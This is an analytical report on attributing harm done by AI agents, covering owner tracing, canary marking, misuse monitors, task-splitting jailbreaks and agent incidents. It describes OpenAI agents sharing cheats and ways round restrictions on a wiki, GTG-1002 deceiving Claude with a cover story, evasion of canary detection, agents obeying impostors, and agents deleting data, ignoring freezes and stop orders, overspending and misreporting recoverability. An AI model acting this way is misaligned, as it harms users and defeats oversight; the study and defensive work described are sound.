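The 75% also covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative file, which made a public outburst likely even though nobody wanted one, or the agent may have made the file more combative itself, one edit at a time. Shambaugh gave no separate odds and suspected a mixture. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests a person wrote that line, while other lines look machine-written. The operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared.

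An outsider could check only part of the disclosure. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author evidently controlled that blog. A separate post in the agent's voice contained the same persona file, minus the last few lines, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could publish there too. Shambaugh acknowledged that the file might be completely made up and that he had no activity logs beyond GitHub. The session transcripts that could confirm or refute the denial would have been on the operator's virtual machine.

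### Linking the German wiki to OpenAI

The second case, by contrast, began with thousands of messages that agents had left on public web pages, and nobody had said whose agents they were.

The site was DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three other researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there and published their findings on 4 September 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises their timeline. The agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

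*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, describes how the researchers linked this activity to OpenAI. The speed of the edits and their narrow focus on technical questions suggested that AI agents were being tested. About half the accounts had names hinting at the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, according to server logs. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards.

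These clues differ a lot in strength. Anyone can choose a username, and a prankster or a rival might well choose that one. Azure has many customers, so an Azure address rules out few suspects. The visits are stronger evidence. According to tbreak, activity fell after OpenAI network addresses reached the wiki on 21 June. Willison's timeline shows no activity from the next day, apart from a brief burst on 1 and 2 July. An impostor could have faked the names and rented Azure machines, but would have needed a reason to stop just when OpenAI's staff arrived.

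OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and that the German activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. In the statements Reuters quoted, the company did not deny that the agents were its own. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Reuters did not name them, so readers have to rely on its judgement of them, but their account fits the logs.

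The researchers knew far more about motive here than Shambaugh did, because the agents had explained themselves to one another in public, posting answers, ways to cheat on tasks and ways to avoid OpenAI's restrictions. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the agents were working on timed, multi-round web-retrieval tasks, and Willison inferred that they left answers for each other to finish in time. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI had wanted any of this. The messages are consistent with agents using unapproved means to reach the goal their testers had set.

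That finding is still provisional, because the researchers had the agents' messages but not their instructions. Their report does not identify the exact test or training task. Willison suggested that if the agents were in training, the process might have rewarded use of the wiki, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. OpenAI's records would be needed to tell whether a later agent was improvising or repeating a trained habit.

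Some of the public evidence was also gone, because the moderator had reasonably treated the pages as spam and deleted many of them before anyone studied them. The server logs exposed people's network addresses, so the researchers released a redacted version of their findings, which makes it harder for other outsiders to recheck the address evidence.

After publication, other investigators looked for the same agents on other sites. Reuters reports that they searched for strings of data that matched text on the German wiki, similar usernames, and the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Everyone Reuters spoke to counted more than ten affected sites, although their counts differed and Reuters could not verify each one. A long identical string posted on two sites at about the same time is strong evidence that both hosted the same group of agents. But it links the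 second site to OpenAI only through the wiki, so a mistake about the wiki's link to OpenAI would carry over to the other sites.

### Planting a marker for the agent to read

Both investigations took days or weeks of skilled work, and the first never produced a name. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quicker method for agents that use a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The victim can see what the agent does, and the vendor can see which account sent which text to its model, but neither can see both. The method connects the two using a "canary", a distinctive piece of content.

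The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts the canary somewhere the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks the vendor to search the sessions active around then. The vendor returns a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an account holder, or pass the details on through legal channels.

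If the operator isn't trying to hide, a made-up reference code in a support message is enough for the vendor to find the conversation. In the researchers' tests, the vendor-side search recovered every code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a web server's replies. Some web agents shorten or summarise pages before the model sees them, which can remove the code, so the authority has to place it in text that the agent is likely to keep.

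An operator who knows about the method can run all incoming text through a program that rewrites it. For this case the researchers use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's topic and layout. Many sessions share any one property, so the authority secretly draws *k* properties from a list of *n*, and the vendor reports a match when it finds at least *m* of them in a session. The list for conversations had 30 properties, so *k* = 5 gives 142,506 possible draws. With *m* = 3, the operator has to remove at least three of the five to avoid a match. The operator doesn't know which five were drawn, so being certain of avoiding a match means removing *n* − *m* + 1 properties, which is 28 of the 30. The researchers chose properties that the agent needs for its work, so removing them should make its work worse.

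The tests used synthetic conversations, real web pages, and an agent solving hacking puzzles. The table gives results for *k* = 5, with *m* set to 3 for conversations and 4 for the other two.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
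| Hacking puzzles | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the list of properties can use targeted rewriting to defeat the method in most conversations at these settings. In separate runs with more properties planted, this rewriting cut the share of puzzles the agent solved from 39% to 17% in one setting and from 31% to 9% in another. The agent solved 46% with no planted properties, so the marking itself also seems to have reduced the number it solved.

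False matches are the bigger problem for attribution. If 10,000 conversations are active in the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% flags about 150 innocent sessions alongside the right one. With *k* = 9 and *m* = 6 the rate falls to 0.20%, or about 20 innocent sessions, but the search then misses roughly a fifth of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list for people to review, and want the threshold to reflect the harm a false match could do. Their marked web pages and puzzle sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones used for comparison, which may have made detection look better than it is. A planted code doesn't have the false-match problem, because a random string is very unlikely to turn up in anyone else's session.

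The method might have worked on MJ Rathbun, which kept reading and answering GitHub comments for days after the attack. A maintainer working with GitHub could have put a code in a reply and asked each large vendor to search its logs for it. The operator's habit of switching models would have slowed the search, but one match at one vendor would have been enough. A new comment may not have been necessary, since the researchers also accept any passage that is long enough and unique within the search window. Shambaugh's rejection message might have worked, provided the vendor still had its logs and searched the hours before the story spread and other people began pasting his words into chatbots.

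The method can't trace an agent running on the operator's own hardware, because no vendor sees its text. It also assumes that the vendor searches honestly. For the German wiki, OpenAI was both the likely vendor and the likely owner, so it would have been searching its own logs for evidence against itself.

### From an owner to a motive

Chocron and colleagues use "agent attribution" to mean only finding the operator, and their method works the same way whether or not the operator meant harm. In one of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent learns that guilt-laden messages keep customers from leaving, and it escalates until it is harassing them. A harassed customer would have much the same messages to show as the target of someone who set out to harass, and a canary would lead to the operator's account in both cases.

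The search identifies a session as well as a name. The vendor's log of that session contains the text that the model received, which OpenClaw does not save on the owner's disk. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had ordered the attack through the agent, the order should be in one of the vendors' logs, along with the persona file as it stood that night. An investigator with legal authority to read that log could probably choose between Shambaugh's first two explanations without relying on the operator.

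Even so, the vendor has records only of what passed through its model, so its log would not reveal the departing sales manager's lie. If an agent obeyed instructions that a stranger had planted on a web page, the search would lead to an innocent operator's account. The log might contain the planted text, but its author would have no account with the vendor.

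## How is a user's intent inferred, and how is it disguised?

Investigators can use a vendor's log to find an account and read what its holder typed, but those words are rarely enough to establish what that person wanted. For example, a user might tell an agent, "Scan the freight company's network and list every machine that runs out-of-date software." Companies pay security testers to do this because old software often has known weaknesses, which they want to fix before anyone exploits them. Someone planning to break in needs the same list. The agent would run the same commands for either user, and the two transcripts could be identical.

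### Evidence of intent, from weakest to strongest

Distinguishing a tester from a burglar depends on the context of the request. The table lists the evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | The tester | The burglar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "The company hired me to test its defences" | The same sentence | It costs nothing to type |
| Earlier requests | Asked for a template for a test report | Asked how long companies keep access logs | Testers ask about logs too |
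| Rephrasing after a refusal | Adds details of the contract and asks again | Claims to be a tester, then a student, then a novelist | Honest people also try again |
| Account links | A security firm pays the bill | Shares a payment card with an account that the vendor banned for theft | Families and colleagues share cards and addresses |
| Use of the result | The list appears in a report to the company | Someone breaks into a listed machine that night | The vendor often cannot see it |
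| Evidence from outside the AI service | The company confirms the contract | Messages to a friend offer the list for sale | It takes time and sometimes a court order |

A user's claim to have a good purpose is weak evidence of innocence, because people who mean harm have every reason to make the same claim. Few people falsely claim a bad purpose, so an admission of one is much stronger evidence of intent.

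Persistence after a refusal is also ambiguous evidence of intent, because models sometimes refuse legitimate work and testers learn to explain themselves better. A user who gives a new and incompatible reason each time is more suspicious, since at most one of the reasons can be true.

Several weak signs of guilt may have a single innocent cause. A security student might ask about access logs, argue with refusals and share a network address with dozens of classmates. An investigator who treated these signs as independent would be counting one fact, that the user is a security student, three times.

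A contract shows that the company agreed to the scan, but it doesn't quite prove good intent. A hired tester can keep a copy of the list and sell it, while a hobbyist whom nobody hired may only want to warn the company. The departing sales manager needed no such permission, so the outside evidence would be emails or witnesses showing what the manager knew.

### How GTG-1002 posed as a security firm

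In 2025, a group of spies posed as security testers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which copies of the model scanned networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data.

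Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure measures labour, not blame, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which the person spent reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Such approvals are better evidence of a person's intent than the time they spent working.

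The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their framework also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate in isolation, so the agents doing them lacked the wider context. The cover story made any single request plausible, and splitting up the work hid the other requests that would have made that story hard to believe.

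Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but does not say which signal or threshold was responsible. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation. Much of what they describe fits poorly with defensive testing. A tester works for a client who has agreed to the test, whereas this group attacked organisations in several countries in parallel. It had Claude extract password records from one technology company and sort the stolen data by intelligence value. The group also seems to have handed its access to other teams for continued use, which no client would want a tester to do.

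Other features of the campaign are poor evidence of motive. At its peak, the group carried out several operations per second, which shows that the work was automated, but a legitimate automated test is just as fast. The group relied mostly on open-source security testing tools, which honest testers also use.

The public evidence that a state was responsible is much weaker. Anthropic calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news article, reports that the company holds this view with "high confidence". The published account describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group that was collecting intelligence. That would fit a state, but it would also fit a contractor or a gang that sells secrets, and nothing in it points to China in particular. Outsiders have to take the company's word for the attribution, because Anthropic published no network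 addresses, no traces of the attackers' software and no comparison with groups that other investigators had already identified. It may have had good reasons to withhold these details, since they can alert the attackers or expose a source, and it did share information with the authorities and the affected organisations.

Anthropic's account also calls for caution because the company can see only the use of its own model, and it used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation. It also reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings to the attackers, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator therefore can't count a break-in just because Claude claimed one in the transcript. Anthropic says it confirmed the handful of successful intrusions. The finding of malicious use is based on how the operation was conducted, so it would hold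 even if the group turned out to work for someone else.

### Splitting a harmful project into harmless requests

Splitting a harmful task into separate requests works because many such tasks have parts that are harmless on their own. A fraudster who wants to steal passwords might ask for a login page in one conversation and a reminder email in another. Many honest people want each of these. An agent without lasting memory starts each conversation with no record of the others, but the fraudster keeps the results and can combine them.

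Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting up a harmful project helps an attacker. They took two projects, a password-stealing kit and an incendiary weapon, and had experts divide each into parts. The researchers gave the parts to nine models in a single message, over several messages in one conversation, or in separate sessions. A run counted as a success if the combined results met at least half the points on a checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for a single message, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failed runs as the researchers spread the work out, which suggests that the models' safeguards detected the project less often.

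Results differed widely between the models behind this average. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, splitting the work made no meaningful difference. Isak and Dressman set the threshold for success at the half-way mark by convention, and a stricter threshold would have given different figures.

They then compared three ways of catching such users, on 336 test cases that mixed attacks with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts.

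| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session | Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | Harmful parts that the account has gathered so far | 75.0% | About 95%, worked out from the other reported scores |

For Magnet, experts list the parts that a known kind of attack requires. A model marks which of these parts appear in the agent's output from each session, and the program combines the marks for the whole account. Harmless sessions and repeats are meant to add nothing. The program flags an account that has collected enough parts of any one attack, so an investigator learns which parts the user has obtained and from which sessions.

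Magnet beat the compressed history by only three percentage points, but its detection rate fell less when the researchers tried to hide the evidence. They repeated one session's messages up to 25 times, so that the copies would crowd other messages out of the 20 that the compressed history keeps. At 25 repetitions, the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% with the compressed history and from 73% to 66% with Magnet.

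Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm and assumed that the attacker used one account. GTG-1002 used several, so a detector that added up activity by user ID would have detected only fragments of that campaign. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity through identifiers that are harder to obtain in large numbers, such as payment details or devices. Magnet also detects only attacks that experts have described in advance.

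The designers deliberately ignore the user's stated purpose, since anyone can invent one. This makes the detector harder to fool, but a flag is then evidence only of what a user has gathered, not why. A company that sends its own staff fake phishing emails to train them would collect many of the same parts as a fraudster. Investigators can use the flag to find which sessions to read together, but they still need the other evidence in the first table to judge the user's intent.

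A user can also disguise a harmful project by splitting it into several requests within a single conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a collection of about 6,200 agent transcripts. In 582 of the harmful ones, the user split the project into three to thirteen requests, and in a harder set the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless requests. They tested 17 versions of a monitor, a second AI system that reads a transcript and raises an alarm. Given one split attack and one harmless conversation, the monitors that judged the agent's actions would rate the attack as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

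The monitors were much worse at finding where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the project, typically a span of ten messages in the split attacks. All the monitors did poorly by that standard. In one example, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be a guess, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop anything.

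An investigator working afterwards can still use a late alarm, as long as it marks the right point in the conversation. Whether the agent should have refused depends on what it could have known at each point, which a score for the whole conversation doesn't show. A person has to read the messages to find where an innocent reading stopped being reasonable. These transcripts were also artificial, since one model wrote both the agent's side and the results of its tools, so real conversations may be harder to sort.

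### Blaming the agent

Conversely, a person who ordered the harm can claim afterwards that the agent acted alone. Courts have dealt with a similar claim, the "Trojan horse defence", for more than twenty years. In this defence, the accused says that somebody controlled their computer using a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but hides a malicious function.

*The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2004) describes the best-known example. Prosecutors in London accused Aaron Caffrey, 19, of an attack that froze the Port of Houston's web server in September 2001. They said he had been aiming at a chatroom user who had insulted Americans and had hit the port's server by accident. His girlfriend was American, and the attack script was dedicated to her. Caffrey admitted belonging to a hacker group but said other hackers had taken over his computer and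 planted the evidence.

Both sides agreed that the attack had come from his computer. The Register (2003) reported that a forensic examination found attack tools on the computer but no trace of a Trojan. The defence argued that a Trojan could have wiped itself, and prosecution experts replied that no such technology existed. The jury acquitted him after about three hours.

The missing traces helped the prosecution less than it might have expected, because a Trojan that erased itself would also have left a clean disk. The prosecution needed evidence that would exist under only one of the two accounts. The dedication in the script came closest, but anyone who knew Caffrey well enough to frame him might have known about his girlfriend. A reporter who attended the trial thought the jury had lost track of the technical argument.

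In other early cases the claim had stronger support. SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* recounts how prosecutors dropped charges of possessing indecent images of children against Karl Schofield and Julian Green after experts found Trojans on their computers, including eleven on Green's. According to Brenner and colleagues, the prosecutors in Green's case also could not rule out that someone else with access to the computer had put the images there. The same article describes the case of Eugene Pitts, an Alabama accountant who blamed a virus for more than $630,000 of undeclared income. The virus had affected his own tax returns but none of his clients'. A fault that appears only where the accused benefits is suspicious, but the jury acquitted him too.

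UMass Amherst's *IP addresses, Peer-to-peer, and Probable Cause* describes how prosecutors usually respond when the accused blames malware. They try to show that the accused was skilled enough to keep a computer secure. They search the disk for malware and, if they find any, check whether it could have done what the accused says it did. If they find none, they look for signs of wiping. They also look for a confession.

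*R v F (2025)* (Ali, 2025) describes a fuller rebuttal, from a recent English trial in which Ali was an expert witness. The police had found indecent images of children on a man's iPhone and Android phone, and he said hackers were responsible. Ali first considered whether this was possible. The defence had cited a phone bill that seemed to show activity while the man was in custody, but the apparent activity came from the way networks bundle data use on a bill. Hacking two up-to-date phones with different operating systems would have required undisclosed software flaws that sell for millions.

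Ali then searched copies of both phones for signs of an intrusion and found no convincing ones. He established that the images came from a group the man had asked to join on Telegram, a messaging app. The app had automatically saved most of what the group shared. The man then accepted that nobody had hacked him and said instead that friends had used his phones while he was intoxicated. The prosecutor answered that the man had asked for images over a Christmas period when he would have been at home, and that he had changed his story each time a defence failed.

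Caffrey's prosecutors had mostly a lack of evidence for the rival story, while Ali had a positive explanation of what happened. This is one case, told by an expert whose conclusions both sides had accepted, but the approach carries over to agents. An investigator should try to find the order, the account it came from and the steps that led from it to the harm, because it isn't enough to show that the records contain no sign of an outsider or a spontaneous impulse.

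Ali had concluded that the man copied some images deliberately but that the app had downloaded the vast majority without his intending it. The jury asked how sure it had to be about intent, and the judge replied that it had to be sure he had meant to download at least one image of each category. It convicted him on every count. An agent can likewise carry out thousands of actions after one order, so proof that the user wanted some of them doesn't establish that the user wanted them all.

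Similar checks apply when a user blames an agent. Investigators can ask whether the agent had the permissions to do what the user says it did, whether the log lists tool calls missing from the transcript, and whether the agent does anything similar in reruns without the alleged order. They can also ask who gained. If the sales manager claimed that the agent had deleted the customer database unprompted, the manager's new job with a competitor would be relevant, as the clients' correct tax returns were to Pitts. The operator of MJ Rathbun made the same kind of claim.

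In one respect, a user who blames an agent has a stronger defence than Caffrey had. His jury had to imagine a Trojan that nobody had found, whereas agents demonstrably do things their users did not ask for and follow orders from people who have no right to give them.

### Orders from people who do not own the agent

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, lasting memory, and access to a command line and Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and had authority over it, although one owner was fictional. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

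The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look obviously harmful. One researcher told an agent, Ash, that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent a file of 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. An investigator who assumed the person giving orders was the owner would conclude that the owner had leaked the data.

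Impersonation makes it even easier to blame the wrong person. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. It then followed orders to delete its memory and configuration files, change its own name and hand over administrative access. The deleted files included Ash's records of its dealings with people, so the deletion also destroyed evidence of who had ordered it. Anyone who relied on display names would blame Chris, but comparing the account IDs would clear him unless the attacker had stolen his account.

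Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added holidays with their own rules. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it tried. Ash's owner had not ordered this, and Ash had agreed to the document before the researcher added the harmful rules. The evidence of intent would be in the document's edit history, outside Ash's own records.

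Sometimes the agent itself suggests the harmful action to someone with no authority over it. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for this and, when pressed, suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved the reset twice, and Ash wiped the email setup that its owner had spent a long time getting to work. The email itself was still on the provider's server. Whether this counts as malicious use depends on whether the researcher knew the owner would lose access, and so accepted the damage, or thought "reset" meant clearing out a few messages.

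Shapira and colleagues leave open who is to blame for such an episode, listing as candidates the person who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the developer of the model. They aimed to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often, and Ash resisted more than fourteen attempts to trick it with fake system messages and similar methods. An owner's claim that "it wasn't me" is therefore believable, but it still needs evidence from the particular case.

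### Honest users who look malicious

Making agents more suspicious of impostors can also harm honest people. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, one of the researchers emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the Discord account that the email described as stolen, and a real thief would have given the same answer. They also rejected every other proof of identity that the researcher offered. The researchers point out that if the email had been true, the real owner would have had no way to regain access.

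An agent can also suspect the wrong request. The agent Doug refused a researcher's request to arrange a meeting with Andy, and in doing so revealed Andy's private email address.

Security testers are especially exposed to false alarms, because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Pramod and colleagues evaluated monitors at a setting that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, a tester with 50 harmless conversations could expect up to five alarms. Because misuse is rare, many of the people such a system flags will be innocent. A vendor that acts on the alarms alone might close the tester's account in the middle of a job for a hospital or a bank. The tester can't easily contest this, because the vendor, not the tester, holds the log and knows which rule the account triggered.

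An accusation that reaches the police can do far more damage. Green faced 13 charges over images that his expert thought had most likely come from Trojans. The case was dropped, but by the time the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote about it, his house had gone to his former wife.

Because mistakes can do harm, the response should match the strength of the evidence. If a user gives a doubtful purpose or makes an odd series of requests, a vendor has reason to question the user or look more closely at the account, and it can pause a risky action while it waits for an answer. Unless the danger is immediate, a permanent ban or a report to the police should wait until investigators know how the user used the result or have evidence from outside the service. For the network scan, they could get that evidence simply by asking the freight company whether it had hired a tester.

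## Were the instructions at fault?

If nobody seems to have wanted the harm, investigators can next examine the agent's instructions and permissions. Four questions help them decide whether these were at fault.

1. Does the harmful act fall within a fair reading of the instruction? "Clean up the old data" might cover deleting a database, but "summarise the complaints" can't.
2. Did anyone state the limit that the agent crossed, or did everyone assume that no one would cross it?
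3. Was the limit still in the text available to the agent when it acted? A rule that the software has dropped from that text can't guide the agent.
4. Did the user know what the agent had permission to do? People who think an agent can only read files will word their requests more loosely than people who know it can delete them.

Faulty delegation is a good explanation if the act fits the instruction, if nobody stated the limit or the software lost it, or if the user was wrong about the permissions. It is a poor explanation if the agent had a clear prohibition in its context and the permissions were what everyone expected. Whether the instructions were at fault differs across four well-known incidents, and most of the public evidence comes from people with a stake in them.

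### A network scan with no spending limit

DN42 is a hobbyist network where people practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on DN42's registry site. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The writer claimed to be an AI agent whose user wanted it to join DN42 and "create an index of the network". The user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The agent asked an administrator to register it, because its system instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. DN42 members told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

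The agent had full access to the AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other paid services, to scan the network "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated everything it had set up. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

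A request to index a network covers scanning it and renting a machine to do so. It is much harder to justify renting 240 processors on the basis of that request. Nobody appears to have set a spending limit, either in the instructions or on the key. The agent respected the one limit it mentioned, at least at first, since it asked strangers to register it when it could have tried to write the code itself. A written spending limit might therefore have worked too, although one example of obedience is weak evidence.

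Some limits came from DN42 itself. According to Lan Tian's post, participants usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the rate reasonable, as requested in the network's policies. An operator could fairly expect an agent joining the network to look up such rules.

The operator must have known that the key could spend money, but may not have realised how long the spending could go unnoticed. According to InfoQ, AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts depend on the same data. A large bill can also have nothing to do with instructions. InfoQ describes a small agency that was charged $14,000 for one day because thieves had stolen its access keys.

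The DN42 members may have added to the cost. Lan Tian's post includes the headings "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggest that some members misled the agent and tried to run up the bill. If so, people steering the agent wanted that part of the cost, if only as a joke.

There are also doubts about the operator. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* reports that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, suspected that an impostor wrote some of the operator's later messages. Lan Tian has conceded that "bankrupted" was an exaggeration. The Context argues that these doubts don't matter, because a key without a spending limit leads to large bills whoever the operator was. That is a sound lesson about permissions, but attributing the harm still depends on what the real operator asked for.

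### A freeze that the agent ignored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live production database despite clear instructions to pause all code changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) presents this only as Lemkin's claim. The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's posts on X, which include screenshots of the agent's replies. The agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and said it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

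No fair reading of a freeze allows deleting a database. Even if a code freeze covers only code, the directive to show all changes first would also cover data. If the screenshots are genuine and complete, Lemkin's instructions ruled out deleting the database without showing him the change first.

It is less certain that the agent had the directive in its text when it acted. Its reply shows that it had the directive when Lemkin questioned it, but that was after the deletion. Lemkin's own post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, leaves the timing unclear. He wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages that day, and that the agent then deleted the database during an active freeze. An investigator would need the full transcript to see when he declared the freeze and whether any later message seemed to lift it.

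In the same post, Lemkin described Replit as "constantly ignoring code freezes". He therefore knew that a freeze was only a request typed into a chat and that the agent might not follow it, yet he kept using the agent while it could reach live data. Geeks Around Globe reports that Replit's chief executive apologised and that the company then introduced fixes such as database separation. This suggests that the product had offered too little protection for live data. On the public evidence, the setup was at fault rather than Lemkin's wording, and the agent also seems to have broken a clear rule.

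The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. Lemkin's question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, already stated that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. A language model accused in this way may simply agree and supply a plausible reason, and "panicked" is the sort of reason a person would give. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that covers database changes, and according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data. Lemkin had also complained of lies or half-truths in an apology email that the agent wrote at his request.

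### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Willison quotes her as telling it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages.

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, OpenClaw's summarising of long conversations, and her condition was lost in the process. Deleting mail was plainly not a fair reading of what Yue wrote, but if she is right, it may have been a fair reading of whatever the summary kept. In the screenshot that Willison describes, the agent's commands include the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", which is consistent with a summary that kept the job of clearing old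 mail and left out the need for approval.

CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that no session logs, full prompt transcript or vendor's analysis are public, so the explanation comes only from Yue. She could still test it by checking the transcript. If the deletions began before the compaction, something else must have caused them.

The loss of an old instruction in compaction doesn't explain why the agent then failed to obey new ones. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) quotes her saying she had to run to her computer to stop it. OpenClaw may have held her messages back until the agent finished its current run, which would be a software fault, or the model may have read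 them and continued, which would be much more worrying. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation describes typing "stop" as a way to interrupt an agent, so Yue had good reason to expect it to work.

Her standing instructions may also have contributed. Someone on X suggested that they told the agent to be proactive. In a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find, but might have missed something and had not worked out that part. CoClaw, by contrast, reports that she had encouraged the agent to be proactive. Her own account is the better source, and it does not settle the question.

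Yue knew that the agent could delete mail, but she apparently did not expect that the instruction restraining it could be lost in a summary. If she had given the agent permission to read her mail but not delete it, the limit would have survived any summary. She was also relying on software that its creator, Peter Steinberger, had described as unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

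### More access than expected

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. In February 2026 the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* reported on a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

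In a public response, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It described the event as extremely limited, saying it had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer had asked about it.

The two accounts are more compatible than the tone of the argument suggests. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, since it called this a "coincidence", according to Gizmodo. In its public statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

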